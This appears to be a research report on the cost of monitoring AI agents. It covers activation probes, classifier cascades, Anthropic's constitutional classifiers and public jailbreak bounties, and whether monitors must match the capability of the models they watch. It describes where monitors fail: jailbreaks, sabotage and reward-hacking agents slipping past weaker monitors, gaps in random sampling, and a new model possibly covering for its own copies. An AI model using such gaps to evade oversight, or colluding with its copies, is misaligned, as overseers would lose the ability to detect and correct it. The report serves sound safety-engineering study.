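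Ord concluded that reinforcement learning helped mainly by letting models make good use of much longer chains of thought. A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. In October 2025, Ord thought reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to keep expanding quickly. Further progress would then depend on longer reasoning, so in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* he expected the cost of using frontier models to rise by orders of magnitude.

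Denain accepted that new abilities can be expensive at first but doubted that they stay expensive. He estimated very roughly that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year. If a complex job cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, at the faster rate it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Developers can cut the cost by training smaller models to imitate the first one, running them more efficiently and teaching them to reason more concisely.

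He also questioned Ord's evidence on training. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Another study Denain cites found that a better training method more than doubled the slope on comparable tests, though the study used much less computing than OpenAI did. Developers may have made reinforcement learning considerably more efficient since o1.

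*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) calculates an hourly rate for AI agents by dividing the cost of a task by the time a person would take to do it. It uses data from METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, agents can complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly rates.

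Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and he listed several weaknesses. METR had apparently estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from those of o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive. His method also treats the spending needed to reach a given task length as the cost of a typical task of that length. If the result depends on a few unusually expensive successes, the typical task costs much less. Denain objected that every model in the analysis was among the best at its release, so the comparison could not show how quickly the cost of matching their abilities fell afterwards.

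Denain has the better evidence on how long a given ability stays expensive, because the MIT data also show its price falling rapidly. Ord's claim about the newest abilities can still be true, since the same data show record scores getting more expensive. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by Ben Cottier of Epoch (2025), describes both trends. Models do better when developers spend more on running them, and each new ability then quickly becomes cheaper.

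Denain's estimate has limits that matter for monitoring. He suspects that below some size, a model can't have strong general abilities however well it is trained. He also says that heavily distilled models are more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Brittleness is a particular problem in a monitor because the most important cases to catch may be unlike anything in its training data. The price of a dependable monitor could therefore fall more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

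### What happens to the ratio

In the worked example, a frontier model checks another copy of itself at a ratio of 22%. Suppose the frontier price stays flat and the price of a fixed level of capability falls fivefold a year. A monitor that needs only today's frontier ability will then cost a fifth as much next year, and the ratio will drop to 4.4%, then to 0.9% the year after.

If every new policy model needs a monitor as capable as itself, the developer has to buy both at the frontier price. The ratio then stays at 22%, however much the price of last year's capabilities falls. But how capable a monitor needs to be may depend on the kind of misbehaviour.

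There is also a middle case, in which the monitor can be less capable than the policy model but has to improve along with it. The ratio then depends on how far behind the monitor can be:

**Ratio = 22% ÷ (yearly fall in the fixed-capability price)^(years behind)**

| How far the monitor is behind the frontier | Price falls 3× a year | 5× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 22% | 22% | 22% |
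| Six months | 12.7% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| One year | 7.3% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Two years | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Rapidly falling prices make monitoring steadily cheaper relative to generating only if developers can let the gap in ability between the monitor and the frontier keep growing. A monitor of fixed ability falls further behind each year, so it moves down the table and its ratio keeps falling. If the monitor must always be within a year of the frontier, it stays in the same row, and its ratio is low but stops falling.

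The table may overstate the savings for monitoring, because the price studies measure the cost of answering test questions, which involves a lot of writing, while monitors mostly read. In Denain's FrontierMath example, the whole saving came from writing fewer tokens. GPT-5.2 charged $1.75 per million input tokens and o4-mini charged $1.10, so switching a monitor from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 would have raised the cost of reading the same transcript by about 60%. Epoch's older method, which looked only at the price per token, is closer to the cost of monitoring in this respect.

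The savings also shrink if developers move their agents to cheaper models. Many tasks don't need the best model available, and if a developer keeps its agents at a fixed level of ability, the same falling prices make both its agents and its monitor cheaper.

OpenAI's price cuts in 2026 lowered the ratio once and then left it unchanged. Early in the summer, the ratio in the worked example was 3.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna checking GPT-5.6 Sol. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, records that the company then cut Luna's price by 80% and Sol's output price by a third. Those cuts lowered the ratio to 1.1%. When GPT-6 arrived, Luna's and Sol's prices all halved except Luna's output price, which fell slightly more. Agents and monitoring both became about half as expensive, so the ratio stayed at 1.1%.

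## How far can small classifiers and staged checks cut the cost?

Developers can lower the cost of monitoring without waiting for prices to fall, by training a small monitor to do one narrow job or running a large monitor only on suspicious cases. In the best-documented example, Anthropic guards its models against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguard added about 24% to the cost of running a model in February 2025 and about 1% in January 2026. That added cost fell much faster than the price of a fixed level of AI ability, which drops five- to tenfold a year. But much of the reduction came from changes that a developer can make only once, and the safeguard had an unusually narrow target.

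### Distilling a small monitor

With distillation, the developer pays for a large model's judgements once, as training material, and a small model then does the daily work.

The developer first writes down what the monitor should look for. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this is a "constitution", a list of principles that separates allowed from forbidden content. It allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. Claude then wrote many sample requests and replies in each category. Anthropic varied their language and style, and trained small classifiers to tell the harmful samples from the harmless ones. It also included harmless requests from a contractor so that the classifiers would learn to let these through.

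The large model can also give the small model a probability, called a "soft label", instead of a yes or no. A soft label of 0.6 marks a close case. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on soft labels from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. Yes-or-no labels from Anthropic's synthetic data worked about as well.

The large model labels each example only once, so the labelling can be slow. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a detector at the company Reflection AI from over a million labelled chunks of agents' work. For each chunk, a language model worked through a fixed set of questions about the company's policy on hacking. When an answer was uncertain, the model went through more specific questions or followed both possible answers. If the two answers led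 to different verdicts, it left the chunk unlabelled.

If each label cost five cents, which is only a guess, a million labels would cost $50,000. That is 0.05% of a $100 million yearly budget for agents, so labelling would barely change a large developer's monitoring ratio. A small company might not be able to afford it.

### Reusing work the policy model has already done

Even a small language model has to process all the text it checks. An activation probe avoids this because the policy model has already processed the text.

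A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations, which carry what the model has computed about the text so far. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

**Probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)**

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that best separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

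Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much computation monitoring takes for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. Gemma itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent to the model's computation.

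A probe has to score text as the model writes it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful reply can open with the same words as a harmless one, and ordinary training would raise the probe's scores for that opening in both. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not raise an alarm, and gave the most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. With these changes, the probe could give harmless openings low scores.

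On about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model (get around its safeguards), the probe did better than a small language-model classifier and almost as well as one about three times that size, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The Reflection AI detector is a more elaborate probe, with about 350,000 parameters and a running memory of the conversation. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large open model that read the text. Alfano and colleagues set the alarm thresholds to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless agent records. The comparison probably favours the probe because it was trained on a huge number of similar examples.

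With 64 people using the model at once, the probe slowed its output by only 0.6%, but it ran on an additional chip, which should also count in the monitoring ratio. If eight chips ran the policy model, a ninth would increase the number of chips by 12.5%, or less if it could serve several copies of the model.

### Combining cheap and expensive checks

In a two-stage cascade, a cheap check escalates suspicious cases to a more expensive one, at an average cost of:

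**Cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost**

If a nearly free probe escalated only 5% of the work to the frontier monitor from the worked example, the ratio would fall from 22% to 0.05 × 22%, or 1.1%. With a free first stage, the saving depends only on the share escalated:

| Share escalated | Saving | Ratio if the second stage costs 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 times | 8.8% |
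| 10% | 10 times | 2.2% |
| 5% | 20 times | 1.1% |
| 1% | 100 times | 0.22% |

The first stage's cost limits the saving. If it costs a third as much as the second stage, the cascade will cost at least a third as much as running the second stage on everything, however few outputs the first stage escalates.

When real problems are rare, nearly all escalated cases are false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful and the first stage wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The second stage will then examine about 500 harmless runs for every harmful one. These false alarms use computing power but don't disturb users, because the second stage can clear them. The first stage can therefore flag runs on much weaker evidence than a monitor that blocks replies by itself.

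The second stage can only catch harmful runs that the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful runs and the second recognises 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Lowering the first stage's threshold would catch more harmful runs, but it would also escalate more harmless ones and raise the cost.

### How Anthropic's overhead fell from 24% to 1%

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's replies. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the system cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate for users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

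Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

Cunningham and colleagues built three successors to the 2025 design and compared them with their own version of it. The old output classifier saw only the model's reply, and some harmful replies looked innocent without the request that prompted them. The first successor, an "exchange classifier", read both together. It cost 50% more than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model now checked the replies.

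The next version was a cascade of two language-model classifiers, which cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. The final version used a probe as its first stage and cost about 40 times less. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines its score with the second classifier's, weighting them 55% and 45%. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

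| System | Computing (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

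A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The cascades were apparently no easier to break than the exchange classifier, although they cost far less. The evidence that the last system was the most robust is weaker, because its testers found only one high-risk vulnerability, and a second would have raised its rate above those of the two systems before it.

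Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The refusal rate improved less than a comparison with the 2025 figure suggests. The last system refused 0.05% of real requests, compared with 0.38% in 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The probe-based system refused slightly more than the two before it.

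Multiplying 23.7% by 1.5 and dividing by 40 gives an estimated final overhead of 0.9%. This estimate is shaky because the systems guarded different models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. Anthropic measured the 23.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the later systems guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Still, Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of about 1%, although the company may have calculated it in a similar way.

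The cost fell roughly 24-fold in eleven months, but only part of that fall is likely to recur. Replacing the exchange classifier with one built on a newer small model, and running it more efficiently, cut the cost about threefold. Developers can expect more such savings as small models improve. Most of the remaining reduction came from adding a cascade and then finding a first stage that adds almost no cost. A developer that has done both can save more only by escalating less often or using a cheaper second stage, so a projection to 2028 should not assume another 24-fold fall each year.

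### Testing the formula on Anthropic's figures

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, and it escalated about 10% of exchanges. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1 unit, the formula gives:

**1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433**

The first stage contributes 0.333 to this total, or 77%, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. They may have calculated it from the same two numbers, in which case we learn little from the match.

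The total cost is a better test of the formula. Running the new second-stage classifier on everything would have cost a third as much as the exchange classifier. By the formula, the cascade should have cut the cost by another factor of 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.433), for a total reduction of 6.9 times. The reported reduction was 5.4 times, so the system cost about 28% more than predicted.

The formula underestimates the cost of the system with a probe by almost the same amount. That system escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built on the same small model. The exchange classifier costs 150 on the table's scale, and the small one costs a third as much, or 50. Checking 5.5% of exchanges should therefore cost 2.75, but the reported cost is 3.5.

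Both gaps would disappear if the second-stage classifier cost about 64 instead of 50, making it 2.3 times cheaper than the exchange classifier instead of three times. Rounding in the reported threefold saving could explain part of the difference. Real systems also have costs that the formula leaves out. Suspicious exchanges may be longer than average, and the second classifier may have to read an exchange from the beginning when the first stage escalates it halfway through. Chips can also sit idle between bursts of work. A developer budgeting with the formula should probably add a margin of about 30%.

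### Savings in other systems

Google DeepMind developed probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares them with language models that read the same requests. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers combined missed attacks and false alarms into one error score, weighting false alarms in ordinary traffic most heavily. Their chosen probe scored 2.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, scored 2.0%.

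They also built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe cleared requests that scored below the lower threshold, flagged those above the higher one, and passed the rest to Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The formula implies that Flash handled about 2% of the work. Errors were lowest when Flash handled about 8%, which would cost roughly a twelfth as much as using it for everything. These comparisons are uncertain because the margins of error mostly overlap. The research informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

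*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller savings for a vaguer target. It looked for conversations in which the AI's response could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems. Its cascades matched language-model monitors at a third to a half of the cost. In one case, a model with 8 billion parameters did as well checking only the 40% of conversations that the probe was least sure about as it did checking all of them. At that share, the formula gives a 2.5-fold reduction in cost.

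The test may understate how much such a cascade could save in practice, because half of its conversations were high-stakes, whereas a probe could probably dismiss most ordinary traffic with confidence. However, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, so the probe may partly have learned to match GPT-4o's labels rather than to detect high stakes.

The same study found that its probe was unreliable as a final check. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. Single words could cause errors. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". A second stage that takes the meaning of the whole sentence into account can correct such errors cheaply, as long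 as they aren't too frequent.

### When probes lose their advantage

A probe adds very little computation only when it runs on the model that wrote the text. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared such a probe with a text monitor on replies from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The probe used that model's own activations and needed about 4.5 million operations per reply. The monitor, Qwen3Guard, has 4 billion parameters and needed about 760,000 times as many operations. It was slightly more accurate, scoring 0.996 to the probe's 0.971, where 1 is perfect.

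Guan and colleagues then used the same probe on replies from other models. To get activations for the probe, they had to replay each reply through Qwen2.5-32B. At two operations per parameter, this takes about 28 trillion operations for a typical reply, roughly eight times as many as Qwen3Guard needs. The probe was also less accurate on replayed text. On replies from a small reasoning model, its score fell to 0.89, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.92, even though the replayed text included the model's hidden chain of thought, which Qwen3Guard was not given.

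Probes need access to a model's activations, which limits who can use them. Developers can attach probes to their own models, and anyone can attach them to an open-weight model they run. Companies that buy access to a closed model usually can't see its activations, and neither can outside auditors who receive only transcripts. They have to pay for a monitor that reads the text, so their ratio of monitoring cost to generation cost may stay much higher than the developer's.

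Probes also need retraining when the policy model changes. Bakker and Louizos (2026) explain in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that a probe's weights apply to one model's activations, and another model may arrange the same information differently. A developer may have to collect new labelled activations, choose which layer to read, fit a new probe and test it. The computing cost is small, but a developer that releases models every few weeks has little time for testing.

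Bakker and Louizos found a way to avoid some of this work. Their probe measures how closely a model's activity on a new text resembles its activity on a few hundred fixed reference texts, rather than using the activations directly. A developer can run the same reference texts through a new model and then use the old probe on it without new labels. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their performance above chance. Some lost much more, even where a probe trained on the new model worked well, so developers would still need to test each one. Most of the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear how well the method works on frontier models.

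Probes can also fail on long inputs. One design that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. Training it on long prompts reduced this to about 1%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The probe they chose missed 3% without that training because it looked for the most suspicious short stretch of text instead of averaging over the whole text. Agents also produce long records, so a probe that works on chats may fail on agent records.

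### Do the savings carry over to agents that misbehave?

Small classifiers are unusually well suited to detecting weapons misuse. The developer can write down what it wants to block, generate as many examples as it needs, and expect the definition to stay much the same next year. Most users ask about other things, so the first stage can clear nearly all requests without further checks.

Misbehaviour by an agent is harder to define in advance. An agent might delete files, copy a password or turn off a test because its task requires it, or because it is doing something its developer would not want. McKenzie and colleagues warn that developers must choose which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each, so they will miss some misbehaviour if they overlook an important concept. For example, a probe trained to recognise data theft may miss an agent that quietly writes bad code.

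Some evidence suggests that probes can handle harder targets. The Reflection AI detector works on agents' records and has to separate attacks from legitimate security work, which can look very similar. But it deals mainly with people misusing an agent under a written policy, so it is only partial evidence.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes directly on sabotage by agents in two sets of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The agents run on large open models such as Kimi K3. On the steps where the study compared monitors, a probe caught more sabotage than every other monitor for every agent, with 1% of harmless steps wrongly flagged. To save money on BashArena, the text-reading monitors checked only every fourth step and the last one, while the probes checked every step.

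The result is encouraging, but the sabotage was part of an experiment. An agent instructed to sabotage a task may show clearer internal signs than one that has rationalized its actions. Developers have few real examples of the second kind for training or testing.

OpenAI's staged system also starts with probes, but its ratio is roughly 20%, about 20 times Anthropic's overhead for weapons misuse. The two figures measure different things, but under the formula, more expensive later stages could produce such a gap. Anthropic's second stage costs less than a fifth as much as generating the text it checks, since checking 5.5% of exchanges adds about 1%. If OpenAI escalated the same share, its later stages would have to cost 3.6 times as much as the work they examine, which is plausible for investigators that reread long runs. So even if probes become as good at spotting misbehaving agents as they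 are at spotting weapons requests, the total overhead may stay higher for agents because each suspicious case takes more work to resolve.

A developer can guard against the probe's blind spots by sending a random sample of unflagged work to the expensive monitor. If that monitor costs 22% as much as generating the work, sampling 1% would add about 0.2 percentage points to the ratio of monitoring cost to generation cost. The sample would eventually reveal frequent misbehaviour that the probe always misses. A single act of sabotage would still have a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the developer would need a better first stage or a much larger budget to catch it reliably.

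## How capable must a monitor be compared with the model it watches?

The forecast for the monitoring ratio depends most on this question, because falling AI prices will keep lowering the ratio only if the capability gap between monitors and the models they check can widen further.

How capable a monitor must be seems to depend on what it has to detect. A fairly weak model can recognise many forbidden actions, but finding a subtle flaw in expert work may take about as much ability as doing the work.

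### Why a weaker monitor might be enough

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which studies the gap in language models' factual knowledge, relates it to the distinction in psychology between recalling a fact and recognising it. The paper also relates the gap to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

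A monitor may have an even easier job, because it doesn't always need to judge whether the work is good. An agent might need a deep knowledge of chemistry to plan an experiment, but a monitor that knows little chemistry can still notice that the agent has sent a password to an outside server. That action doesn't become harder to recognise as agents get better at chemistry. The monitor may also be able to read the agent's chain of thought. If the agent writes that it will delete a test it can't pass, the monitor only has to understand that sentence.

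OpenAI has evidence that checking code takes less work than writing it. Writing a correct change can require a broad search, while a few targeted checks may be enough to show that a change is wrong. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an automated reviewer with different token budgets on bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the writer had used. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. The reviewer and the writer were the same underlying model, so the reviewer used fewer tokens because it did less work, not because it was less capable.

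Cutting the reviewer's budget reduced detection faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. In everyday use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on AI-written code, but the two groups of changes may have differed in other ways.

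For clearly dangerous actions, OpenAI uses a monitor that reasons only briefly. Its Auto-review feature runs GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort to decide whether a coding agent may act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed a review and the monitor denied seven. In simulated tests, the monitor blocked 99.3% of attempts to trick the agent into running hostile code or sending data out, and 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent tried something like weakening security settings.

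However, GPT-5.4 was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, so these results don't show that a weak monitor would be enough. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and what the user wanted. Deleting a folder may be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for, so even a check for forbidden actions can require some judgement. OpenAI also warns against relying on Auto-review to catch an agent strategically hiding its intentions.

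### Why monitors might have to keep up

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly every judge rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when they came from stronger models.

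Wrong answers from weak models often contained obvious errors, such as contradictions. Strong models more often made one early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, which made the whole answer look sound.

The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results. When a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution 39% of the time. A monitor that works this way needs much of the policy model's expertise. It also has to redo much of the work, which would raise the monitoring ratio even if the monitor were cheap per token.

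A more capable judge didn't always help. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve them. On hard maths problems, it levelled off at about 65%, where 50% is chance. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for strong models' maths answers. With either judge, discarding the answers it rejected raised accuracy by at most about ten percentage points. Because neither helped much, a developer could save money on this task by choosing the smaller judge.

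This study covers honest mistakes on exam-style questions, so it applies more directly to careless work than to theft or sabotage. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. But the explanation for the pattern doesn't depend on their age, and a saboteur would have an additional reason to make bad work look sound.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found something similar for cheating. The researchers trained eight models to exploit loopholes in maths tasks, then had monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters read the models' reasoning. Larger monitors did better, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was only slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, despite using about five times as much computation per token. Stronger models were harder to catch, which the researchers attributed to the quality of their written reasoning. A fixed monitor may therefore miss more cheating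 as the models it watches improve, even if it can read their chain of thought.

A monitor can flag a run after finding one forbidden action, but to clear the run it has to rule out every serious flaw. An agent usually can't provide a short calculation, like 83 × 97, that proves its code has no hidden weakness. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of how to train models that check code, notes that small models can predict many of the results of running a program. Predicting them reliably is much harder when the program has been rewritten to mislead the checker, or even in a way that doesn't change what it does. The largest general-purpose models struggle with this too. *The Future of Facts* cites research in which models were better at generating than at verifying, the reverse of the usual gap.

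### What OpenAI's monitor-scaling experiments found

In December 2025, OpenAI published experiments on how much a better monitor helps. OpenAI had many monitors watch the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, and varied how long each monitor reasoned. The tests came from a suite of 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In some tests, the monitor had to work out whether a hint had changed the agent's answer, and in others, whether the agent had cheated on a coding task.

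Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models monitored better when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI then had monitors watch another model, o4-mini, and showed them only its chain of thought, only its actions and final answer, or everything. The monitors improved faster with additional reasoning when they could read the chain of thought.

Longer reasoning might therefore make up for a monitor's smaller size. In the report's first worked example, a small monitor that wrote ten times as much had a ratio of 8%, while a frontier monitor that wrote a short verdict had a ratio of 22%. If the two caught the same problems, choosing the small one could cut the developer's monitoring bill by almost two thirds. This saving would be less likely without access to the chain of thought, because the small monitor would gain less from each extra token of reasoning.

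In these experiments, more capable monitors did better against the same agent. That isn't enough to forecast how capable future monitors must be, because we would also need to know how quickly monitoring gets harder as agents improve.

### Putting the gap into a formula

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* offers a way to estimate both effects. Its researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system that chess players use. The chance that the overseer wins is:

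**Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))**

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has a 9% chance.

A model's rating in a game also depends on its general ability, which the researchers measured by how people rank chatbots. They expected the relationship to have three stages. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating rises linearly with ability. The rating levels off once the model plays as well as possible.

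In the middle stage, the slope of the line shows how much a model's rating improves for each point of general ability. If the agent improves, the monitor needs to gain the same number of rating points to keep its chance of winning constant. It follows that:

**Required gain in monitor ability = gain in agent ability × (agent's slope ÷ monitor's slope)**

If the slopes are equal, the monitor has to improve as much as the agent does. If the agent's slope is half the monitor's, the monitor has to improve only half as much as the agent, and if the agent's slope is zero, a fixed monitor stays equally effective.

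The four games gave different answers:

| Game | What the overseer does | Which side gained more from general ability | What the monitor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Overseer; opponents gained almost nothing | Little or no improvement |
| Wargames | Tries to contain an AI in a simulated company | Overseer; opponents gained almost nothing | Little or no improvement |
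| Mafia | Finds the hidden enemy in a group | Overseer, though both gained | Slower improvement than the agent |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for hidden flaws in programs | Opponent | Faster improvement than the agent |

Backdoor Code is closest to what coding agents do, so its result is the most worrying. But the more capable opponents did better mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. Among working flaws, those from more capable opponents were no more likely to get past the overseer. A fixed monitor might therefore keep catching the same share of working flaws for longer than the slopes suggest. However, the programs were short and people could often spot the flaws easily, so this may not hold for large software projects.

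The slopes show how the odds of successful oversight change, but not whether those odds are good. The researchers projected how often oversight would succeed when the opponent's general rating was 400 points above the initial overseer's. They allowed for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one. Oversight was projected to succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, where guessing would give 50%, and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other games. These projections assume the fitted lines continue without levelling off.

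Other research is mixed on whether monitors or agents are gaining. *Evaluating Red Team and Blue Team Capability for AI Control* applied a similar formula to six models of increasing capability. For each point of general capability, monitors gained about 16 rating points on agents when researchers had tuned both sides' instructions, and lost about 14 when they had not. Both estimates have wide margins of error. If the result holds, careful work on a monitor's instructions could determine whether it keeps up with the agent it watches.

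In January 2026, METR reported that when an agent's reasoning is hidden, monitors miss more as the agent becomes more capable relative to the monitor. This favours the view that monitors must keep pace with the models they watch, at least when they can't read the reasoning. METR used a small set of tasks and called the work early-stage. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists scaling laws for automated monitors among its goals, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says this kind of evidence can show which safeguards are necessary and how cheaply developers can provide them.

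### Should the newest model be the monitor?

OpenAI's monitoring lead thinks it makes sense, on balance, to monitor mainly with the company's most powerful models and use older ones as a supplement. Critics object that a model may not report misbehaviour by a copy of itself. If a new model had learned to pursue a hidden goal, its copies might share that goal and overlook the evidence.

The monitoring lead accepts that OpenAI needs to watch for and measure this, but says the main problem the company has seen is agents that are obsessed with completing their task, or with seeming to. A monitor with the same flaw would presumably prioritize completing its review over protecting the agent, but it might still produce a review that only looks thorough.

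Copies of a model can also make the same honest mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models repeated checks by the same monitor or related ones, where each mistake by the policy model has its own probability of getting through. Repeating the check hardly helps with mistakes that get through nearly every time. The paper recommends measuring a monitor on mistakes the policy model actually makes, because a monitor that is excellent at catching random errors can still miss many of the policy model's.

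Suppose a monitor misses 20% of problems. If three copies of it made independent mistakes, together they would miss only 0.8%. But if half of the misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, the three copies will still miss about 10%.

A different model may not miss the same problems. If an older monitor caught only half of all problems, but its misses were independent of the newer monitor's, one check by each would also miss 10%. The misses would probably overlap, though, since some problems are hard for every model. Zhou and colleagues cite research that found checks by models from a different family particularly effective. A developer could run a competitor's open-weight model for this, since sending confidential records to the competitor may be unacceptable.

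Older models aren't always cheaper. This table uses the launch prices from earlier in the report and assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra writes 100,000 tokens, which costs $4.00. Each monitor reads all of them and writes a 2,000-token verdict.

| Monitor | Released | Cost of the check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $1.06 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $0.145 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $0.28 | 7% |
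| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $0.56 | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $0.88 | 22% |

GPT-4 Turbo would cost more than Astra and would almost certainly be a much worse monitor. GPT-5 is a better choice for a second opinion, since adding it to an Astra monitor would raise the ratio from 22% to 25.6%. Asking Astra for three verdicts instead of one would raise the ratio to about the same level, 26%. In the example with the shared blind spot, both options would catch about the same share of problems. The advantage of adding GPT-5 is that it protects against a new model that covers for its copies.

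Small versions of new models are another cheap option, but developers often distil them from the large ones, so they may have the same flaws. An older model that predates the suspected problem would be safer in this respect. A developer running its own models should also compare chip costs, because list prices include a profit margin that may differ between models.

A developer could instead reduce the gap by using a less capable policy model. Zhou and colleagues tested this on fairly easy maths problems, with GPT-4o as the judge. The open model Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B before GPT-4o filtered their answers, and 2.5 points more accurate afterwards. Pairing a cheaper policy model with a strong monitor would raise the monitoring ratio, but it might cost the developer less in total. This wouldn't work for tasks that only the best agents can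 do.

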